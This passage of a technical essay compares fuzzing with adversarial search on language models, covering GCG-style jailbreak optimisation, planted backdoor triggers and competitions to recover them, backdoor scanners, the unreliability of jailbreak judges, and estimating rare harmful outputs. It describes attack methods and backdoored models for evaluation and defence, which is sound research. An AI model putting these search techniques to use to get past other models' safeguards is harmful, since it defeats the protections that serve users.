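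This problem is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a chosen reply. The vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so the search can identify the tokens one at a time, in order, and can tell at once whether each guess is right. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so trying them in random order would take about 25,000 guesses per token on average. This is like the four-byte check once it is split into four single-byte checks. In a search for a prompt that produces a chosen reply, all the tokens affect the loss together, so a token that is right in combination with others may look wrong on its own.

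Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* that GCG can fail even when the vocabulary has only two tokens. They trained small transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s and compared GCG with a method that never backpropagates through the model. There are only 64 possible six-token prompts, so they could score them all. In one group of tasks, GCG's prompts ranked between 5th and 16th on average, while the other method's usually ranked in the top three. Each position had only one alternative token, so long shortlists of replacements didn't cause GCG's poor results. GCG probably got stuck because it changes one token at a time and keeps only the best result.

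In another task, which used 50-token prompts to make the model write correctly matched brackets, GCG's prompts succeeded 61% of the time and the other method's about 2%. The other method also requires knowing the simple statistical process that generated the training data, so nobody could yet use it on a chatbot.

### Little for taint tracking to rule out

Taint tracking let Angora ignore nearly all the input bytes in its demonstration program, but it would rule out almost nothing in a language model. To compute the next token, the model's attention layers give a weight to every earlier token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the vector at each position depends on the whole text up to that point, and that under fairly general conditions no two texts produce the same set of vectors. Every token therefore affects the vectors, and a taint tracker, which records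 only whether an input has an effect, would mark every token.

The effects differ greatly in size, though. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) took prompts that GCG had generated to imitate ordinary ones, removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. Usually one token had a very large effect and the rest had little. In one prompt, removing the final full stop changed the output by 16.2 on their scale, compared with 2.8 for the next most important token and 0.7 for the third. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern.

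The single most influential token was most often punctuation, but Cardoso's team found that the gradient tends to undervalue punctuation. The two studies used different models and goals, so their findings only hint that the shortlist may omit some of the most useful swaps.

Measuring influence by removing tokens can't fully replace taint tracking. If a byte never flows into a condition, no value of that byte can affect the condition, so Angora can safely ignore it. But a token with little influence may only be the wrong token for its position, and a different one there might change the reply completely. A search needs to find the positions where a change would matter, which the removal test doesn't show. NeuronFuzz uses the gradient to find them. This is less demanding than GCG's use of the gradient, because the gradient doesn't have to predict the result of any particular swap.

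### Tokens that change when someone types them

GCG works with a list of tokens, but a user types text, which the tokenizer may split into a different list. Suppose a search ends with the tokens "book" and "shop" side by side. The tokenizer may encode the typed text "bookshop" as one token. The model then receives an input that GCG never tested, and the loss may be much higher.

GCG and several other methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison turn each candidate into text and back into tokens, and discard it if the tokens have changed. GlitchMiner similarly checks single tokens and skips "unreachable" ones, which the tokenizer doesn't produce again from their own text. Fuzzers for ordinary programs, such as AFL, don't need this check, because a program reads exactly the same bytes back from a saved crash file.

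The check makes the jumps even harder because it removes some of the swaps chosen using the gradient. Without the check, a developer who feeds token lists directly to a model could report failures that no user can cause.

### Searching between the tokens

Another approach, continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a blend of tokens instead of a single one. The search adjusts the proportions by ordinary gradient descent, which can take steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable, and converts the blends into real tokens along the way or at the end.

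Converting a blend back into a single token can undo all the reduction in loss. For example, if the loss is again (e − 1)² and the vocabulary contains only the tokens at 0 and 4, a blend of three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second gives e = 1, where the loss is zero. But no token is at 1. Rounding to the token at 0, which has the larger share, returns the loss to its starting value of 1, and rounding to the token at 4 gives a loss of 9.

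Relaxations mostly perform poorly on real models. The two in Ben-Tov and Sharif's contest were among the weaker methods. In the test of recovering prompts from hidden states, a relaxation recovered none, while the search over actual tokens recovered them all.

A tester can also search directly for embedding vectors, without requiring them to match any token. Vectors that stand in for part of the text this way are called a soft prompt. This search is much easier because the vectors can take any values. But a soft prompt that makes a model produce harmful output is not a failing input in the fuzzing sense, since nobody can type it. Similarly, changing a variable in a program's memory with a debugger can crash almost any program, but the crash does not show that some input file would have the same effect.

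### Letting a language model write the candidates

Soft prompts are more useful if they can be translated into text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on a harmless puzzle in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). They used a system prompt to instruct Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. Given only the numbers, each search method searched for a system prompt that made them as probable as possible. Each method had 20 attempts, five for each of four animals.

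Their own method, SALVE, works in three stages.

1. It trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
2. It puts the soft prompt in the place of the system prompt and asks the model to state its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round the model proposes 64 continuations, SALVE measures the true loss of each on a sample of the data, and the best four go through to the next round.

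The gradient guides a search through vectors, where small steps are possible, and trial runs then check the text that the model proposes. The gradient therefore never has to predict the effect of swapping one token for another.

| Prompt | Loss on the number lists | Attempts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.410 | |
| No prompt | 0.523 | |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |
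| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| PGD, a relaxation | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA, a relaxation | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |

GCG closed almost half of the gap in loss between no prompt and the original prompt, so its gradient and trials worked in a narrow sense. But its prompts were gibberish, and when the researchers used them as system prompts, the model named the right animal as its favourite only 7% of the time, compared with 4% with no prompt and 88% with SALVE's prompts. Both relaxations reached a lower loss than GCG here, unlike in Ben-Tov and Sharif's contest, but their prompts were just as useless. A search over tokens can evidently lower its loss in ways unrelated to the behaviour the tester is looking for.

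OPRO's results show that a language model's suggestions aren't enough by themselves. OPRO had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts based on the scores of earlier attempts, without using a gradient. The prompts were readable but had a higher loss than no prompt at all. All the other methods had at least as much computing time as SALVE, so computing time doesn't explain SALVE's lead.

The puzzle suited SALVE in one respect, because it had a short, readable answer. Some prompts that make a model misbehave may have no short, readable description, and a model trained to refuse may not write one. SALVE also needs the model's weights to train its soft prompt.

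Cardoso's team combined the two sources of candidates more directly. Their method, also called ADAPT, starts from texts generated by the model, then takes about half of its swaps from the gradient's shortlist and half from the tokens that the model predicts are likely. Across 486 features, it beat GCG on 70% and BEAST, a search that uses only the model's predictions, on 84%. ADAPT also keeps several separate groups of texts, which may explain some of its advantage. GCG beat BEAST on only 56% of features, and the two tended to fail on different ones. GCG did better on features in the model's early layers, and BEAST on those in the last layers. These different failures are a good reason to use both kinds of candidate.

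## Can search find a trigger that was planted on purpose?

Researchers compare fuzzers on programs with injected bugs because they know where the bugs are. Similarly, they can train a language model to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret phrase, then check whether a search finds the phrase. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or trojan, and the phrase is its trigger. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* gives the same reason for planting triggers in image networks, and adds that natural faults may differ from planted ones. Injected software bugs may also differ from natural ones.

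A planted trigger is the closest match in a language model to a guarded branch. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a rule with two cases. For a prompt x, a reply y and a trigger T,

P(y | x) = P_target(y | x) if x contains T, and P_normal(y | x) otherwise.

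This resembles the check `x == 0xdeadbeef`, which almost every input fails.

### A guarded branch with no distance to read

Angora can shrink the distance between two numbers a program compares, but a neural network has no explicit comparison between its input and the trigger for a fuzzer to intercept. A tester who knows the unwanted output can compute its probability, but that probability may not rise when only part of the trigger is right. If it doesn't, the tester has about 3.4 quadrillion combinations to try for a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 150,000.

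Whether part of a trigger can set off a model's planted behaviour has to be measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models that had a five-token trigger, using random selections of its tokens. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, and they warn that extra training could stop a model from responding to near misses at all. A search would then get no signal from partial matches, like a fuzzer that faces the four-byte check and can't split it.

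Coverage feedback would not necessarily help a fuzzer find a planted trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and found that sparse autoencoder features separated prompts containing the trigger from others almost perfectly. So activations can reveal a trigger once it is in the prompt, but a fuzzer would get that signal only after producing the whole trigger, unless parts of it also cause unusual activity.

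### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

This competition's organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 target strings, such as a damaging computer command, had ten triggers. Entrants received the weights, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets.

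Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain the two scores in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. Both use BLEU to measure how closely two texts match.

- **Recall** measures recovery of the planted phrases. For each planted trigger y, the scorers took the entrant's closest guess x and averaged the results: (1/|Y|) × Σ max BLEU(x, y), where Y is the set of planted triggers for one target.
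- **Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR)** measures the effect. The scorers ran the model on each guess and compared its output with the target string.

Results for the smaller model show how far apart the two scores can be.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA, a relaxation | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT, a descendant of HotFlip | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
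| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly every target, but its recall was no better than chance. Random sentences from text resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted phrases.

A better optimiser would not have closed this gap. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), report that when they started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed at only about 33% of them. From the rest it moved to other phrases that made the target more likely, and 50 steps cut the loss by about 30%. Angora's distance at the four-byte check reaches zero only at the planted value, but GCG's loss was often lower at other phrases, so reducing it could lead the search away from the planted trigger. This problem is separate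 from errors in the gradient's linear estimate, since GCG checks each swap against the true loss. The team tried several other losses that might have favoured the planted phrases, without success.

They also found that a known trigger for one target was a good starting point for finding a trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes within one to three steps. Nobody has explained why this works, but the planted behaviours may share some internal structure, which a tester could exploit by using known triggers as seeds.

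Real defenders would usually have less information. Straznickas and colleagues point out that they may not know the bad outputs, have any example triggers or hold the original model. Under some cryptographic assumptions, recovering the trigger might be impossible, although Maloyan's team notes that published demonstrations cover only toy models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap between the scores as a reason to doubt trigger recovery as an auditing method. It also hypothesizes that the gap grows with model size.

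### A competition on universal backdoors

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) set a more open task. They trained five Llama-2-7B models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. Each model had its own string, which worked on any request, so entrants had no fixed target output to aim for. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model.

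A separate reward model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The organisers averaged the scores over a private set of questions and added up the five averages. They received 12 valid submissions.

| String added to each request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
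| First place, TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place, Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place, Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

Entrants came much closer to the planted phrases than in the 2023 challenge. Krystof Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for the final punctuation mark. But the winning team's string for model 4 scored higher than the planted one and shared no tokens with it, so a high score did not mean that an entrant had found the phrase.

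The two best entries relied on comparing the models with one another. All five models came from the same base model, and both teams guessed that training had moved the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. TML kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in every other model. This reduced about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for model 1. Random search became practical because 62 tokens form only about 900 million five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. The comparison served the same purpose as the dictionary that lets AFL pass magic-value checks, since it used the models under test to find tokens likely to be in the trigger.

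Gradients also helped TML on models 1 and 4, which tended to refuse in the same words each time, and Cod got its largest improvements from gradient-based GCG steps inside a genetic algorithm. But Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender will seldom have several sibling models with different triggers. They had also strongly trained the triggers into the models and announced that some were readable English, which helped Mitka guess missing pieces.

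### What newer methods use besides gradients

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft takes candidate triggers from the model's memory. Models often memorise parts of their training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, lets it write freely under 510 sampling settings, and collects strings that recur. It then tests fragments of those strings on ordinary prompts, looking for three signs of a trigger:

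- the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the fragment;
- the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens;
- the reply it would normally have given becomes unlikely.

The scanner scores each fragment by a weighted sum of the three, then checks whether the ten highest-scoring fragments change the model's output. It doesn't require gradients or any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour.

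The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. All 41 shared the same trigger and output, so this detection rate may not hold for other backdoors. On six models trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five. In one of those five, the trigger it found did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

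The method also depends on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model of their own. They use a second model instead. They train a clean public model to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then score each new prompt x by how far the two models still differ, summed over the layers:

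s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖.

Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, which gives a search the partial credit it needs before it finds the exact phrase. On two models from Rando's competition, the ranking of 518 groups of prompts scored 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.31. The test was somewhat favourable, because the experimenters had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method finds prompts related to the trigger, but the tester still has to find the phrase itself. *Automatic backdoor detection in CI*, a conference talk, describes a similar technique for software, which fuzzes a program and flags inputs that make it behave differently than it does on representative ones.

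Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, address a different difficulty, which is that ordinary words can imitate a trigger. They studied models that sort texts into classes. If a backdoor makes a model call bad film reviews positive, a search for words with that effect will mostly find words of praise. They therefore rank a candidate z by

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, so it is low for an effective trigger. C measures how far z moves the model's activations towards those of genuine examples of the target class. The penalty pushes down words that work because of their meaning. In one model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and λ = 50, it had this effect:

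| Word | M | C | Rank by M | J | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 16.6 | 2,354 |
| A word from the planted phrase | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 5.8 | 2 |

On ten copies of Qwen3-4B, each with a three-token trigger, their search recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in one set-up and all 30 in another. Without the penalty, the same search recovered 5 and 8 respectively, and none of the gradient-based methods recovered more than 8. Exact recovery is therefore possible when the loss separates planted phrases from natural ones.

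The search is slow, though, because it scores every token in its list. It took 1,400 minutes on a smaller model. A version that uses gradient descent on embedding vectors took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it can't identify the trigger phrase. Both versions need a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have.

### When a different trigger is enough

A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce some harmful output does not need to find the planted phrase. Any input that triggers it and that ordinary users could type proves the fault, and the developer can reproduce the fault and delay the release.

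Finding an input that forces a particular output does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. GCG can force chosen texts out of models with no backdoor, such as Vicuna. In one of Li's comparisons, the best three-token phrase moved a poisoned model to the wrong class with a margin of 0.999 and a clean model with a margin of 0.997. An auditor looking for sabotage therefore needs evidence that distinguishes poisoned models from clean ones, such as the memorised examples or unusual attention patterns used by Microsoft's scanner. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) shows that models can be told apart without judging the recovered phrase. In one round on language models, two teams' trigger-reconstruction methods achieved an AUC of 1.00, which means they ranked every poisoned model above every clean one. The report cautions that these methods assume a small,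 consistent trigger.

Repairing the model is more demanding, because training it to ignore the phrase a search found may leave the planted one working. Bullwinkel's team also cites earlier work in which adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. A developer who has the exact phrase can also search the training data for its source and watch for people using it. A substitute found by GCG would probably not appear in the training data or in users' prompts.

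The distinction also affects how researchers should compare search tools. In LAVA-M, an input that sets off an injected bug must contain the required value, so any tool that causes the crash has also found the value. In the 2023 challenge, the same entry scored 99% for causing the planted behavior and 17% for finding the trigger. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later competition, on models that write code, which also scored the two separately. The score for causing the behavior is more relevant to ordinary red-teaming, but a string that proves the fault can understate how harmful it is. On model 1 in Rando's competition, the best string anyone found scored −7.0, while the planted trigger scored −12.0 (lower is more harmful).

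## Can a harmful output play the part of a crash?

In the 2023 trojan challenge, the scorers could compare a model's output with a known target string. Ordinary red-teaming has no such string, so a judge has to decide whether a piece of free text is harmful. Software testers don't have to make that kind of decision about a crash. Detecting one takes almost no effort, nobody disputes that it happened, and the same input usually causes it again.

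### Judges compared with human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges' verdicts with the majority of three human labels on each of 596 replies. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's creators had trained for this purpose, and the other three were small chat models given a short instruction. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, includes a similar check on 500 replies. The figures in the last column for Gao's judges are calculated from their published precision and recall.

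| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Gao) | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Gao) | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Gao) | 6% | under 1% |
| Language model judge (*SARSteer*) | 98% | 14% |

The choice of judge can therefore determine the result. People considered 45% of Gao's replies harmful, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 53% and Qwen2.5-3B flagged 3%. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models may do better. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people on 96 of 100 replies. But those replies were easy to judge, since the three people almost never disagreed.

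Judges often react to surface features. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were replies that began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. Judges also make the opposite mistake. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful text, the chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. Some replies are hard to classify because they neither refuse nor help. Gao notes that StrongREJECT (2024), a set of harmful questions with its own automated grader, had already shown that many apparently successful attacks were "empty" in this way.

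The least favourable results come from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attack methods on four open models, kept the replies that StrongREJECT's grader had flagged, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The text gives 78% as the harmful share, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss.

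Every reply in the set had already triggered one grader, so the set contains few of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Judges may therefore do better than chance across everything a model writes. But the set does resemble the successes a search would report, and testers depend on the judge most for those.

Labellers also have to agree on what counts as harmful. Schwinn's labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. By that standard, some of the "empty" replies that StrongREJECT warns about could count as successes.

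### When real failures are rare

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 prompts and 10 of them cause real failures. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. It therefore gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. With p for the share of prompts that cause failures, r for the share of failures caught and f for the share of harmless replies flagged,

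share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

On Gao's 596 replies, about 99% of the same judge's alarms would be correct, because nearly half of those replies are harmful. A judge's precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor estimate of its precision in a search where failures are rare. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, but this works only if the precision was measured on replies like those in the search.

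The judge in this example is also better than any in the table. With the HarmBench classifier's error rates, the tester would get about 1,600 false alarms. The true number would probably be lower, since most replies in such a search are plain refusals, which should be easier to recognise than the harmless replies in Gao's set.

A judge is still useful as a filter. In the example, the tester reads about 109 replies instead of 10,000 and misses only one failure. A second judge with the same error rates would reduce the 109 to about 8 real failures and one false alarm if the two judges made mistakes independently. But Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' mistakes are not independent. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

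### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

A fuzzer acts on thousands of a judge's verdicts before anyone can check the final list of alarms. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal. Among 100 variants of a prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Among 500 variants, it is over 99%, so a search that stops at the first alarm would almost certainly report a success even though the model refused every time.

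Feedback makes false alarms a bigger problem. If a false alarm puts a prompt into the pool, the fuzzer will produce more prompts like it, and the replies to those are likely to mislead the judge in the same way. AFL doesn't have this problem with crashes because almost all of them are real.

Best-of-N, one of the methods Schwinn's team tested, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and looks for any reply that the judge flags. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Across several methods, human readers did not find the replies consistently more harmful as the search went on. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), however, reports that optimising against an imperfect judge still increased genuine harm after a similar correction.

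Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first. If a share q of flagged replies are real, the chance that at least one of K is real is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

With q = 22%, one flagged reply gives a 22% chance of a truly harmful output, and ten give a 92% chance of at least one. The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, so it overstates the chance when the ten replies are rewordings of one another. The rule used by Hu and colleagues, which requires five unsafe replies out of five, likewise protects against occasional errors but not against a judge that always misreads a certain kind of reply.

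### Stand-ins for distance

A verdict of "refused" also gives a search no gradient to follow, so searches use stand-ins, which are numbers that change more gradually and should be related to harm. The table shows how a search can reach its goal on each stand-in while the output stays harmless.

| Stand-in | What success on it means | Why the reply may still be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a set opening phrase | The model is likely to start by agreeing | It may then refuse or write nothing useful |
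| Internal score, as in *NeuronFuzz* | The model's activations no longer indicate a harmful request | The model may have misunderstood the request |
| A judge's graded score | The judge rates the reply as more harmful | The wording may have misled the judge |

Angora derives f from the comparison that decides a branch, so the program takes that branch once f reaches its goal. With a language model, an agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. In Akar's experiment, for example, Gemma-2-2B usually failed to answer in German even when the search had aimed for a German opening.

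Including a judge in the objective doesn't necessarily close the gap. GCG-REINFORCE modifies GCG to use a judge's verdicts to guide its token swaps. Among the replies its prompts drew from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge ranked harmful replies above harmless ones only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 64% for ordinary GCG. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that such searches can exploit the judge's weaknesses.

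A stand-in can also miss real failures. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different wordings, but a search guided by the probability of one fixed text doesn't count the others.

### A failure with a probability

Because a language model samples its reply, a prompt causes a failure only with some probability. A developer can reproduce a reply by fixing the random seed, but that doesn't show how often users would get a similar one.

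Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often checking a single reply misses harmful ones. They put 313 plainly worded harmful questions from StrongREJECT to five models. For each question, they took one reply in which the model always chose the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 more. The table gives the share of questions with at least one reply that StrongREJECT's grader rated harmful.

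| Model | Single reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate grader can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the questions on which the model never failed. The grader flagged any of Olmo's replies on only 17.9% of questions, so its error rate there must have been lower, but some of the larger figures may include many false alarms. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders are a source of error.

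Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell's team had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to get past the refusal. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The smaller estimate is too low to check by sampling, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

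These probabilities could also give a search the measure of distance it lacks. A prompt that fails once in a thousand replies is closer to reliable failure than one that fails once in ten million. Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates to guide a search. However, each estimate takes hundreds of replies, far more than a single verdict, and the search would still depend on the judge.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

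A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query may never appear in testing, but a service that receives a million queries a day has a 63% chance of producing it at least once on any given day. Several teams have therefore tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur.

Angell's team used importance sampling. They changed the target's activations to create a less safe version, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. With p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply x, and h(x) = 1 if the judge flags it, the estimate from k replies is

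(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

For example, a harmful reply with a probability of 1% in the altered model and 0.001% in the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in ten thousand.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method pauses the model while it is writing many replies at once and groups the unfinished replies, for instance by their activations. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

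Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to become harmful. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the first 50 become harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Like a fuzzer, the method spends more effort on promising candidates, but its weights correct for this. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the replies, although poor groups make it less precise.

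Both methods estimate the probability of a bad reply to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead asked how often random prompts would cause a particular output. They used small models with one, two and four layers that always chose the most probable next token. They looked at tokens that the models would output with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

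Methods that searched for prompts that caused the output did best, including one adapted from GCG. Another method was less accurate but could work where search fails, because it did not need to find such a prompt. It split the model's final activations into two parts, recombined parts from different prompts, and counted how many combinations would produce the output. Similarly, a random value has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the four-byte check, and we can calculate this without knowing which value passes. Wu and Hilton make the same point about cryptographic hashes.

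Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to these small models and showed that a search over tokens often found no example of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves through the space of activations in stages, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method could be the better choice where missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

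### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. For each query, they measured the probability p of the unwanted behaviour and converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases.

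Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled replies and checked for key terms, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. More seriously, the method assumes that future queries resemble those in the test, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may change their queries in response to what the model does.

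### Counting failures without an address

Software testers can group crashes by where they occur in the code. This is imperfect, since one flaw can cause crashes in several places, but the location gives testers a starting point and often leads the developer to the fault. A harmful reply doesn't come with a location like this. Grouping replies by the wording of their prompts is unreliable, because differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness and similar prompts may exploit different ones.

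Testers usually group prompts by their text instead. Hu and colleagues use bigram similarity, which measures how many adjacent pairs two texts share. They count a successful prompt as new only if its similarity to every earlier one is below one third, a limit they chose by looking at examples. To count topics, they convert prompts into vectors and group those that lie close together. Both methods reduce repetition, but neither measures how many separate faults a developer would have to fix.

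The grouping also affects any estimate of what testing has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches animals in a forest. Each test is an animal, and each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the program or a crash location, is a species. If many species have turned up only once, testing has probably missed others.

Good-Turing estimation turns this into a number. If f₁ types have appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test will show a new type is approximately

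f₁ / n.

If a tester has run 250 prompts and seen 10 types of failure exactly once each, the next prompt has about a 4% chance (10 / 250) of showing a new type. This is because any one of the 250 prompts, if it had come last, would have shown a new type only if no other prompt had shown the same type, and that is true of 10 of them.

The 4% estimate depends on how the tester groups failures and on how accurately the judge identifies them. If the 10 types were really five, each seen twice, the estimate would fall to zero. If every harmful reply counted as its own type, the estimate would equal the failure rate and would not fall with more testing. If the judge had wrongly flagged six of the 10 types, the estimate would be 1.6%.

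Even with perfect grouping, the formula assumes that every test is a random draw from the same distribution. Guided search breaks this assumption because each result influences what the fuzzer tries next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Estimates based on past tests therefore understate how productive future tests will be. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), the 2021 paper showed that earlier estimators significantly underestimated the remaining risk.

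Near-copies of prompts add to the problem. When a fuzzer finds a new type of failure, it will often alter the successful prompt and find the same type again. That type no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls even though the tester has learned nothing about other failures. One remedy is to base the estimate only on prompts drawn at random from a fixed source. The estimate would then describe what that source is likely to produce, which may not match what users or attackers type.

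### Failures that a program can check

Some harmful actions resemble crashes because a program can detect them. If an agent must never send a file outside the company, a program can check the log of its tool calls to see whether it did. VeriGrey's tests on AgentDojo relied on such checks. They need no judge, take little compute and always return the same result for the same log. The log also makes failures easier to group, because it shows which tool the agent misused and at which step.

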